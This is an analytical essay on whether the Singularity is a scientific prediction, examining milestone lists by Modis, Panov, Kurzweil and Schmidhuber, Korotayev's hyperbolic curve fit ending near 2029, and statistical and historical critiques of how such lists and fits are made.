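# Is the Singularity a Scientific Prediction or a Metaphysical Narrative?

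## What the convergence argument claims

The convergence argument is the claim that the major turning points of cosmic, biological and human history have come at shorter and shorter intervals, which shrink towards zero at a definite date. In recent versions, that date usually falls in the first half of the twenty-first century. Many writers call this date "the Singularity", a word that also has other meanings. Historians, physicists and computer scientists have all proposed versions of the argument, and they disagree about what to expect when the date arrives.

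### The six steps

A complete version of the argument has six steps:

1. Choose the milestones, meaning the events that count as major turning points.
2. Measure the gap in years between each milestone and the next.
3. Fit a curve to the gaps, so that one equation describes how they shrink.
4. Read off the endpoint, the date at which the fitted equation gives an infinite value.
5. Name a cause that could have produced such a curve.
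6. Interpret the endpoint, that is, decide what (if anything) will happen then.

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev goes through all six in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He takes a list of 27 milestones compiled by the forecaster Theodore Modis, running from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. For each milestone, he calculates a milestone rate by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. Modis dates the Industrial Revolution to about 1775 and the next milestone, which groups modern physics, radio and the motor car, to about 1900. The gap is 125 years, so the milestone rate at the Industrial Revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 a year.

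The best-fitting curve for these rates was

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the milestone rate and t is the calendar year. For 1775 the equation gives a gap of 124 years, almost exactly Modis's figure. The match is looser elsewhere: Modis's dates leave about 6,100 years between the invention of agriculture and the first writing and large civilizations, while the equation gives about 5,400. As t approaches 2029 the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the rate grows without limit, so the endpoint is 2029.

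Korotayev proposes a feedback between people and technology as the cause. More people means more inventors, and better technology lets the population grow faster. This covers only the human part of the record, a very small part of a list that begins ten billion years ago.

Korotayev disagrees with others who accept the curve about the sixth step. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by several orders of magnitude around 2029, and thinks it more likely that the date marks an inflection, after which the pace of change slows for a long time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, looking at the same list of milestones, expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a "global polyfurcation" near the middle of the century, a point at which history could branch in several directions. The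 curve cannot show which of these forecasts is right, because it has been used to support all three.

### Three meanings of "the Singularity"

Much confusion comes from using one name for three different ideas.

One is the idea just described, an accelerating history with an endpoint. Another is the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that machines able to improve machines would set off rapidly accelerating gains in capability. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in the 1960s. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This reasoning does not depend on the dates of past events or on whether history has been accelerating.

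The remaining idea is that there is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced it in a January 1983 column for *Omni*, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point as hard to see through as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. This claim is about what people can know and does not depend on a curve. Even a perfectly fitted curve with an endpoint would not by itself show that life afterwards was unknowable.

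The three ideas are easy to confuse because the best-known essay on the subject contains all of them. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) begins with the acceleration of technological progress, quotes Good on the intelligence explosion, and describes the result as a point where "our models must be discarded". But Vinge based his own forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, a much narrower trend than the history of the world. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

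Writers can accept some of the ideas associated with the singularity without accepting the others. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three features, which he called acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That may be a fair description of the writers he had in view, but Korotayev's version has acceleration and an exactly dated endpoint but no superintelligence. Eden himself discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step will be a sharper break than earlier ones.

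Eden also lists quantities that authors describe as accelerating, including computations per second per dollar, economic growth and the flow of energy through a system. These have units, and two people who measure them should get similar answers. "Milestones per year", however, depends on which events someone chooses to list. The argument considered here uses such lists to claim that history is accelerating toward an endpoint. The intelligence explosion and the horizon are relevant only where an author uses one of them to supply a cause or an interpretation.

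### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a curve has an endpoint at all depends on the kind of growth it describes. Let N be any growing quantity and dN/dt the amount it gains per year. In exponential growth the yearly gain is proportional to the quantity itself:

dN/dt = kN

The percentage rate of growth, k, is constant, so N doubles at fixed intervals. At 1 per cent a year, it doubles about every 69 years. N becomes enormous, but it is still finite at every date.

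In hyperbolic growth the yearly gain is proportional to the square of the quantity:

dN/dt = kN²

Now the percentage rate is kN, which rises as N rises. Dividing both sides by N² and integrating gives the solution

N = C / (t* − t)

where C equals 1/k and t* is a date fixed by the starting value. Each doubling of N uses up half of the time left before t*, and the next doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before. The halving intervals add up to a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1, which is how infinitely many doublings fit in before t*. Mathematicians call t* a finite-time singularity, or a pole.

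The difference is hard to see at first but later becomes obvious. Both quantities in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 1 per cent a year.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Yearly growth rate of the hyperbolic quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 | 4% |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 | 8% |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.72 | no finite value | no finite value |

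Milestones at shrinking intervals can follow the same mathematics. In the simplest case, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber counted backwards from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years (*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, 2006). He placed the spread of modern humans out of Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow 256, agriculture 128, and so on down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime, so that each milestone falls halfway between the previous one and 2040. He allowed an error of about 10 per cent on each date.

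Schmidhuber calls this speed-up exponential, which is correct when counting from event to event, since each gap is a constant fraction of the one before. Measured in calendar time, however, the speed-up is hyperbolic. If the next gap is always half of the time remaining until 2040, the milestone rate is 2/(2040 − t), which is Korotayev's equation with a slightly different constant and an endpoint eleven years later. Much of the loose talk about "exponential" history comes from not specifying whether growth is measured by event or by year.

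Korotayev makes this complaint about Kurzweil in particular. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve has no endpoint, so the date has to come from something else, such as the year in which computing power passes a level the forecaster has chosen. Korotayev also points out that Kurzweil's book includes a drawing of a hyperbola, to illustrate what mathematicians mean by a singularity, a few pages after his chart of milestones, and that Kurzweil apparently did not notice that the two curves had the same shape. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025), a later version of the paper, shows the two fits side by side. The hyperbolic curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the milestone rates and the exponential curve for about 28 per cent. Given the list of milestones, this is good evidence for a hyperbolic shape over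 an exponential one, but it doesn't support the choice of milestones.

No real quantity can follow a hyperbolic equation all the way to t*, which makes the equation awkward to forecast with. Korotayev's equation gives about two milestones a year for 2028, each supposedly of the same rank as the Industrial Revolution, and about 25 a year by the last month before the endpoint. Long before the rate became infinite, there would be no time for the events to take place. The endpoint is therefore best understood as the latest date by which the equation must have stopped working. Growth might then level off along a logistic curve (an S-shaped path that slows towards a ceiling), collapse, or continue at some high but steady rate, and the equation gives no basis for choosing among these outcomes.

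### Where the idea came from

Histories of the idea usually begin with the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the American historian Henry Adams had the idea earlier, and his texts support this. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams observed that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He treated this as a measure of progress in general, extended the acceleration back into prehistory with admittedly rough figures, and called the result a law as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics". Doubling every ten years is exponential growth, so this version had no endpoint.

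Adams found one five years later, in an essay dated January 1909 and collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases and supposed, by a loose analogy with electricity, that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ended in 2000 instead, the limit would fall in about 2025.

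Adams's scheme already contains most of the later argument, including a curve, a date and a physical analogy used in place of a cause. He even left the sixth step open, since he thought the outcome might be an indefinitely long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces. He offered the scheme as a guess for physicists to improve. Its results depend on the unit of time, a flaw he does not mention. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or 5 years. Intervals that halve, like Schmidhuber's, avoid this problem because half of a period is the same length in any unit.

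The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin called the culmination of evolution the "Omega point". Schmidhuber dates the term to 1916 and borrows it for his own endpoint, which is a date on a timeline, whereas Teilhard's meaning was religious. The critic Megan O'Gieblyn, whom Fisher and Severini cite, has found strong parallels between Teilhard and the later singularity writers, and possibly a direct historical link.

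Von Neumann's part in the argument rests on one sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which appeared to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later authors have turned this into a forecast by von Neumann. Ulam's sentence contains no date, curve or list of events, and describes only where progress appeared to be leading. It also doesn't mention thinking machines, and Vinge, who quotes it, remarks that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind.

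Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993 then tied the word to superhuman intelligence, and for a while the argument from the long historical record received less attention. The physicist Alexander Panov returned to it at a Moscow astronomy seminar in November 2003, where he presented a list of turning points in the history of life and civilization and plotted their frequency instead of the time between them. Frequency is only the reciprocal of that time, but on a graph of frequencies the curve climbs towards a particular date that can be calculated. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide audience in 2005, with charts of the time to the next event and a predicted date of 2045.

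In his paper a year later, Schmidhuber laid out the pattern and then, unusually, asked whether it might only reflect the way people allot memory to the past, with recent centuries getting more room than remote ones. Korotayev says he too had serious doubts at first about the milestones of both Modis and Panov. He took them seriously only after the two lists, drawn from entirely different sources, gave him nearly the same equation, with endpoints of 2029 and 2027. The date also matched one that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had derived in 1960 from world population. This agreement is the main reason to take the convergence argument seriously.

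### Law, direction and purpose

Three terms from outside mathematics recur in the debate. Big History is the study of the past from the Big Bang to the present as one account. Korotayev and LePoire's *The Singularity in Big History* quotes the International Big History Association's description of this subject as "the integrated history of the Cosmos, Earth, Life, and Humanity". Big History writers usually describe a rise in complexity through a series of "thresholds", and Nazaretyan, among others, has used the endpoint to date the next threshold.

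The philosopher Karl Popper used "historicism" to mean the view that history follows discoverable laws of development that allow people to predict its future course. He objected that a trend is not a law. Adams, who inferred a law of progress for all ages from sixty years of coal statistics, shows how easily a trend can be mistaken for a law.

Teleology is the explanation of events by the end they supposedly lead to. Fisher and Severini find it in Kurzweil, who describes the Singularity as our "destiny" and the spread of order through the universe as the purpose of technological change.

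Not everyone who draws the curve goes that far. Korotayev and LePoire warn that a trend towards a singularity does not mean that the singularity will happen, which is a much more modest position than claiming a destiny or a law. A projection is a claim about what follows if a pattern continues. A forecast is a claim that the pattern will continue, and a claim about purpose is an explanation of why it had to. The six steps let an author move from projection to purpose while using the same graph throughout.

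## How the milestones are chosen

Every point on that graph is an event that somebody chose, so the list-maker's habits of judgement directly affect the curve. Most of the debate concerns four lists, which Modis, Panov, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber presented between 2002 and 2006.

### Where the lists come from

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had already made and found twelve (Modis, 2002, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*). They include the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a table from a symposium on the history of life at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a list that the biochemist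 Paul Boyer sent him without dates. Modis added one of his own. Only he and Boyer had set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The other compilers mostly wanted to put events into perspective.

The thirteen lists contained 302 dates, many for roughly the same events. To merge these, Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that are longer for earlier periods, choosing the buckets so that each held one cluster. The peaks of the clusters became the 28 "canonical" milestones.

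Each date in this list is therefore an average, and it only loosely matches the event in its label. The list puts the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs at about 55 million years ago, some ten million years too late. In a magazine version of the list, Modis dated the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years ago. Korotayev took this for a misprint and used 11,000. But the table in Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, again puts agriculture at 19,200 years ago and the first cities at 11,000. The labels do not affect the curve, because it is fitted only to the dates.

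The most recent milestones have the least support. Among the twelve outside lists, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and it compressed all of modern science and technology into one entry dated to the present. Modis says he added his own list partly to fill this gap. As a result, the milestones dated to 50 years ago (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) and 5 years ago (the internet, the human genome) come only from his list.

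The starting point matters too. Modis started with the Big Bang and counted everything in its aftermath as part of the same milestone. A physicist who counted those events separately would get a burst of early milestones and then a long slowdown. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) also describes cosmic development as decelerating for a few billion years after the Big Bang. Even with the early events combined, Modis's first gap (5.5 billion years) is shorter than his second (6 billion). Kurzweil started with the Milky Way, which leaves 27 milestones whose gaps shrink at every step but one.

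Kurzweil also published a chart that combined fifteen lists of milestones. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, objected that all the data came from two of Modis's own articles. These contained fourteen lists, and Kurzweil had made the fifteenth from Modis's average of thirteen of them. An average falls among the points it averages, so it cannot corroborate them. Modis added that two of the fourteen were not independent. He had supplied the dates for Boyer's list and guessed the dates for his own, and the other twelve lists had heavily influenced both. Another came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fourteenth, by Richard Coren, measures the age of its last two events from the year 2140, so a date in the future is part of the data.

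Panov's list has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. They include the oxygen crisis that killed off many early microbes, the rise of the mammals, the Neolithic revolution and the beginning of the Middle Ages. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) writes that there is "no exact method" for choosing the events, offers the list as a hypothesis for discussion, and says that each date could move by up to 30 per cent without harming the analysis. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) uses the same 20 events as data.

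### Schmidhuber's list and the historian of 1525

Converted into calendar dates, the halving list that Schmidhuber counted back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes looks like this.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Ten per cent error | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | ± 4,100 years | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | ± 2,050 years | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | ± 1,020 years | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
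| 64 | 3080 BC | ± 510 years | Writing, first high civilizations |
| 32 | 520 BC | ± 260 years | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | ± 130 years | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | ± 64 years | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | ± 32 years | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | ± 16 years | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory |
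| 1 | 1960 | ± 8 years | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | ± 4 years | Personal computers, World Wide Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | ± 2 years | Left open in 2006 |

The milestones match their assigned dates only loosely. The margin of error for the 1400 entry runs from 1336 to 1464, but the entry includes the Mongols' arrival in central Europe in 1241 and the start of the Reformation in 1517. The margin for the half-lifetime entry runs from 1996 to 2004, but the entry includes the Web, which Schmidhuber dates to 1990. Most entries also combine several developments, and with that much freedom, something important could be found for almost any date in the last thousand years.

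Schmidhuber saw the danger and advised readers to treat the list with skepticism. He explained that he was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, so he had a motive for finding patterns that ended in time for him to see the Singularity. He suspected a similar bias in the historians Kurzweil cited, since they were all contemporaries.

He then imagined a historian writing in 1525. Western printing appeared around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the next would be 12 years, then 6, then 3, and history would converge around 1540. The historian could also have added other recent events that seemed momentous at the time but that people have since mostly forgotten.

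Schmidhuber's explanation is that memory may compress the past. A person's memory, or a society's history books, might give equal space to successively longer periods further back in time. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as the period between four and eight, although the second is twice as long. Only a few memories from each period would survive, so the remembered events would be closer together near the present, regardless of what had actually happened. He thought this might explain why so many prophets throughout history have announced that the end is near.

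The historian is invented, and three dates have only two gaps between them, so a halving pattern is easy to find. The example shows that the illusion is possible, but not that anyone in 1525 fell for it or that the modern lists are a case of it.

### Even spacing on a logarithmic scale

A list-maker with a good memory can produce the same effect. On a linear timeline from the first stars to the internet, all of recorded history would fit into the last hair's breadth. List-makers therefore usually use a logarithmic scale, on which each tick marks an age ten times greater than the one before: 10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) works out what happens if the list-maker then spaces events evenly along this scale.

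Let t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on be the ages of the events in years, starting with the most recent. Even spacing on a logarithmic ruler means that

log tᵢ₊₁ − log tᵢ = the same constant for every pair of neighbours

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of their ratio, so the ratio of neighbouring ages is also constant. Call it r:

tᵢ₊₁ / tᵢ = r

Subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying by tᵢ gives

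tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (r − 1) tᵢ

The gap between two successive events is therefore proportional to their age. Events 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago are 90, 900 and 9,000 years apart. With r equal to 2, the ages halve at each step, as in Schmidhuber's list. The derivation uses no historical facts, but the gaps still shrink towards zero at age zero, the date the list-maker counts from.

To check the idea, the post plotted Modis's gaps against their ages on linear axes and fitted a straight line, which accounted for only 70 per cent of the variation (an R² of 0.7). This is also a poor test, because on linear axes a few events from billions of years ago determine the fit, while all of human history sits in one corner.

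Dividing each age in the list by the next is more informative. For the 27 milestones Kurzweil used, 25 of the 26 ratios lie between 1.5 and 4, and a typical milestone is a little over twice as old as its successor. The exception is the last step, where the age drops from 50 years to 5. The list is thus close to evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from the Milky Way to the transistor. Modis's sorting must have helped, because milestones cannot be spaced very unevenly when each bucket holds one and the buckets grow steadily longer.

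Some of his raw material shows no acceleration. The last eleven entries in Sagan's calendar run from 4,800 years ago to the present at intervals of 400 to 500 years, because Sagan gave an entry to each second of his cosmic year, and one second stands for about 475 years. Modis remarked that Sagan seemed "driven by the structure of the time buckets". In the UCLA table, invertebrates, fish, land plants, coal swamps, dinosaurs and flowering plants appear at 600, 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100 million years ago. Both lists are good evidence that the scale a compiler has in mind can determine the spacing of the events, though neither proves that history was steady over those periods.

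Counting ages from the present also explains why the endpoint always seems close. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that a version of Kurzweil's chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. Kelly was building on the journalist Kevin Drum, who had noticed that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about 30 years short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been coming about a week apart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. His answer clarifies what he expects at the endpoint, but it does not explain why major inventions were not arriving weekly.

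People who compile milestone lists have good reason to stop short of the present. In *2006*, a history of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) noted that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. Modis's later work illustrates this difficulty. In his 2024 paper, he wrote that no new milestone had appeared in 25 years, although an exponential trend would have produced five, and suggested that AI might form part of a cluster around 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone that had already happened, as important as the internet. Modis (2026) dated it to 2023 in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He may well be right about AI, but the count of recent milestones went from none to one because he changed his mind about what qualified.

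The 2026 list, which has 14 entries and covers only human history, also changes the dates of older events. It dates the domestication of fire to 700,000 years ago and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to 300,000. In the canonical list, *Homo sapiens* came first, at 555,000 years ago, and fire followed at 325,000. Modis acknowledges the "inherent subjectivity" of such choices and says he checked his against the views of Nobel laureates and other reputable sources.

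### Whether the lists are independent

Korotayev has a serious reply to all this. If the pattern came from one compiler's quirks, a second compiler working separately should not reproduce it, and Panov did. He and Modis did not know of each other's work. Modis used only sources in English, whereas 18 of the 30 works Panov consulted were by Russian scientists and another nine were Russian translations. Korotayev found no source in common between them. (Panov's English paper does cite the Encyclopaedia Britannica, as Modis had, so Korotayev took his data from the earlier Russian version.)

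The events differ too. Only one milestone, the origin of life 4 billion years ago, has roughly the same name and date in both lists, and at least seven of Modis's 27 have no counterpart in Panov's. Modis lists ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, among them the first flowering plants and the first orangutan. Panov lists seven in that period, including two that mark new periods in the making of stone tools. The two lists nevertheless lead to nearly the same equation.

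This is good evidence that neither man tuned his list to match the other's. It is weaker evidence against a shared habit of selection. Two people who draw on different sources but space their milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale will choose different events and get similar curves, which is what Korotayev found. Lists of quite different lengths also give similar equations. The milestone rate is 2 divided by the age if each milestone is twice as old as the next, as in Schmidhuber's list, and 1.5 divided by the age if each is three times as old. All these equations put the singularity near the date from which the compiler was counting.

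The small overlap is also a problem for the other side. If life and civilization went through a definite series of great revolutions, two careful compilers should have named more of the same ones. A defender could answer that the lists are samples, and that two pollsters who interview different people can still arrive at the same percentage. That is a fair point, but polls can also agree because their samples are skewed in the same way, and both compilers could easily share a preference for recent events.

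Panov's choice of sources is a more specific reason for doubt. For human history he followed the periods set out by the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, and by his own account both had already argued that history accelerates. Diakonov had written in 1994 that the acceleration implied a "singularity of history" in the near future. Kapitza had estimated that each phase was between 2.5 and 3 times shorter than the one before, and Panov's own figure was 2.67. Kapitza was also among those who extended von Foerster's population curve back into prehistory. So the human part of Panov's list came from authors who had already found the pattern he was testing for, and the agreement between his endpoint and von Foerster's is less of a coincidence than it first appears.

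### Lists that could settle the matter

A better list would come from a rule, fixed in advance, that defines a milestone in terms that apply equally to the Bronze Age and the 1990s. People who did not know the list's purpose would then apply the rule. If the intervals between milestones still shrank in the same regular way, compilers' habits would be a much less likely explanation for the pattern.

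Nottale, Chaline and Grou compiled 14 dates for the main economic crises of Western civilization, arranged by the dominant economic centre of the time. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that the dates run from the Neolithic to the United States in 1975, and that the intervals between them converge on 2080, give or take 30 years. That central date is half a century later than Korotayev's. This list at least has a stated subject, but it gives Rome and Byzantium one crisis each and Great Britain four between 1775 and 1935, so the compilers were probably looking more closely at the recent past.

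Old lists would make an even sharper test. If the acceleration is real and converges in the twenty-first century, then lists of the events that people thought important in 1525, 1700 or 1850 should converge there too, allowing for larger errors. If it comes from the way people look back, each list should converge shortly after its own date. Henry Adams provides one ambiguous data point. Writing in 1909, he got an endpoint of 1921 but allowed that it might be 2025. Chronicles and universal histories survive from all these periods, so nobody has to imagine what a historian of the time would have listed. A modern list cut off at 1500 would not be a substitute, because the person who chose its entries was still looking back from 2000.

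## How milestones become a curve with an end date

To get an end date from a list of milestones, someone has to turn the dates into numbers, choose a family of curves, and find the curve in that family that best fits the numbers. Korotayev described his procedure clearly enough for anyone to repeat it, and readers can use his published dates to check how much of the result depends on the list and how much on the method.

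### Korotayev's fit, step by step

Korotayev first divided one by each gap between milestones to get the milestone rate at the start of that gap. Modis's 27 milestones yield 26 rates, because the last one (the internet and the human genome) had no successor yet. Panov's 20 revolutions yield 19.

He then changed the way of measuring time. Kurzweil's charts count years before the present, whereas Korotayev counted the years left until an endpoint he did not yet know. Call this number x. Any trial endpoint, say 2040, gives each milestone a value of x, and the pairs of x and milestone rate can go on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a graph, every formula of the type

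y = C / x^β

is a straight line. The constant C sets its height and the exponent β its steepness. Different trial endpoints shift the points slightly and so lead to different lines. Korotayev kept the endpoint whose line had the smallest total of squared misses.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone rates | 26 | 19 |
| Best endpoint | 2029 | 2027 |
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
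| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Both exponents are so close to 1 that he dropped them, which leaves 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's. The exponents impressed him more than the two-year difference between the endpoints.

In his reading, milestones occurred about once a century when the endpoint was 200 years away, once a millennium when it was 2,000 years away, and once every million years when it was 2 million years away. The rate rises tenfold whenever the time remaining falls to a tenth.

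### What the constant means

The equation has a simpler form. Suppose a milestone occurs with x years left before the endpoint, and the next one occurs when a fraction q of those years remains. Then

gap = x − qx = (1 − q)x

milestone rate = 1 / gap = [1 / (1 − q)] / x

This is Korotayev's equation, with C equal to 1/(1 − q). The next gap begins with qx years left and lasts (1 − q)qx years, which is q times as long as the one before. If C is 2.054, q is about 0.513, so the equation is equivalent to saying that each gap is, on average, about half as long as the last.

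Any constant rate of shrinkage gives an exponent of 1, because x appears to the power of 1 in the derivation whatever the value of q. Gaps that shrink by two-thirds each time would give the same exponent as gaps that halve. An exponent above 1 would mean that early gaps took up a larger share of the remaining time than late ones. With Modis's 1.003, that share falls from about 52 per cent at the birth of the Milky Way to 49 per cent in 1950. The exponent is therefore a good check that the gaps shrank steadily, but it isn't a separate discovery.

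The number 2 also has no deeper meaning, because it depends on where in each gap the rate is placed. Korotayev assigned each rate to the milestone at the start of the gap. If he had used the milestone at the end, when only qx years were left, the constant would have been 1.054. He mentions in a footnote that Alexey Fomin, who reworked Panov's calculations, used the middle of each gap and got a constant closer to 1 than to 2.

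Dropping the exponent also makes the two lists look more alike than they are. Even the small change from 1.01 to 1 matters, because when x is 4 billion years, x to the power of 1.01 is about 25 per cent larger than x. Refitting both lists with the exponent held at 1 gives constants of about 1.97 for Modis and 1.67 for Panov. The gaps between milestones then shrink at each step by a factor of 2 for Modis and 2.5 for Panov, close to the 2.67 that Panov calculated himself. The two lists produce curves with the same shape and roughly the same endpoint, but different rates of acceleration from one milestone to the next.

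### Where the date comes from

The curve covers ten billion years and ends in 2029, but solving the equation for one gap at a time shows that not all the gaps between milestones imply that end date. The end date implied by a single gap is the date of the milestone before it plus 2.054 times the length of the gap.

| Milestone in Modis's list | Gap to the next | Endpoint implied by that gap alone |
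|---|---|---|
| First mammals | 71 million years | 64 million years ago |
| Cambrian explosion | 220 million years | 22 million years from now |
| Fall of Rome | 901 years | 2411 |
| Renaissance | 314 years | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 years | 2032 |
| Modern physics, radio, motor car | 50 years | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 years | 2042 |

The gaps between ancient milestones help establish the constant, but they cannot fix the end date to within a million years. That date depends almost entirely on the last few gaps, and two of the milestones that define those gaps appear only in Modis's own list.

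The quality of the fit also depends very little on the endpoint. Refitting the constant and exponent to Modis's list gives an R² of 0.9986 with the endpoint fixed at 2000, 0.9988 at 2060, and 0.9984 at 2100. The best value is 0.9989, at 2029. With only 26 points, the difference between 2029 and 2060 is too small to rule out 2060.

The date also depends on the method. Panov fitted the dates of his revolutions directly, assuming that the time left before the endpoint shrinks by a constant factor from each revolution to the next. He got 2004, while Korotayev got 2027 from essentially the same list. Korotayev also cites Sergey Grinchenko, who in 2001 used a similar series and a different technique and got 1981. The close match between 2027 and 2029 therefore comes from analysing two lists in the same way. Korotayev warns against taking such closely matching dates too seriously, and says there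 is "a very high degree of coincidence" in them.

### What a high R² is worth

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, with 1 a perfect fit. A high R² is easy to get here, though scores of 0.999 are rare in the study of history and Korotayev understandably found them astonishing.

Korotayev's R² applies to the logarithms of the milestone rates. The gaps in Modis's list span about eight orders of magnitude, from 6 billion years down to 45 years, so nearly all the variation is the difference between geological time and modern times. A curve that gets this difference right will score close to 1 even if it misses individual gaps widely. Korotayev's equation is typically off by about 20 per cent. It gives 1.07 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, where the list has 1.65 million, and 102 million years between the first mammals and the first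 flowering plants, where the list has 71 million. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a Technology Liberation Front blog post about Kurzweil's version of the chart, objects that doubling or halving any value barely moves its point on such a graph.

The two quantities on the graph are also related by construction. The time left at any milestone (x) is the sum of the gap that follows it, all the later gaps, and the time between the last milestone and the endpoint, so a long gap always comes with a large x. Even a history with no regularity except that its milestones came before the endpoint would fit well. If each milestone used up a random share of the remaining time, anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, a list of 27 would still typically score about 0.99.

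The informative part of Korotayev's result is therefore the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, which shows that the lists he used are more regular than random shares would be. Modis's sorting of events into ever-shorter time buckets would help to explain the regularity of his list. Panov used no such buckets, yet his list is about as regular, so a defender of the curve can fairly ask where the regularity of its older, biological part came from. A habit of spacing events evenly on a logarithmic scale could produce it, but nobody has shown that Panov had that habit.

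Statisticians face this problem when they test whether the sizes of things such as cities or fortunes follow a power law, which is also a straight line on doubly logarithmic axes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) argues that a low R² is a good reason to reject a power law, but a high R² is weak evidence for one, because other curves can look like a power law over many orders of magnitude. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a survey of statistical tools, includes a simulation in which a straight line had an R² of 0.96 although the data did not follow a power law. It also examines real data on the number of links between political blogs. The straight line had an R² of 0.90, but the points visibly curved, and a different distribution fitted almost all of them much better.

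In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) raised a similar objection to Kurzweil's use of correlation. He pointed out that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, though either would describe the other terribly. He preferred chi-square, which sums the squared misses after weighting each by its expected error, so a lower score means a better fit. For US economic output, which Kurzweil had called exponential, an exponential curve scored 3,250 and an S-curve scored 1,112.

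Korotayev compared his curve with only one alternative, an exponential curve in calendar time, which fit the milestones poorly. A more demanding comparison would include a curve that ends in the year the list was compiled and a curve that levels off. Both are nearly indistinguishable from his up to the 1990s. To tell the three apart, a researcher would need to fix a rule for what counts as a milestone, fit each curve only to events before a cut-off date, and calculate how probable each curve made the later milestones. The comparison would also have to penalize curves with more adjustable constants, since extra constants improve almost any fit.

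### Exponential or hyperbolic

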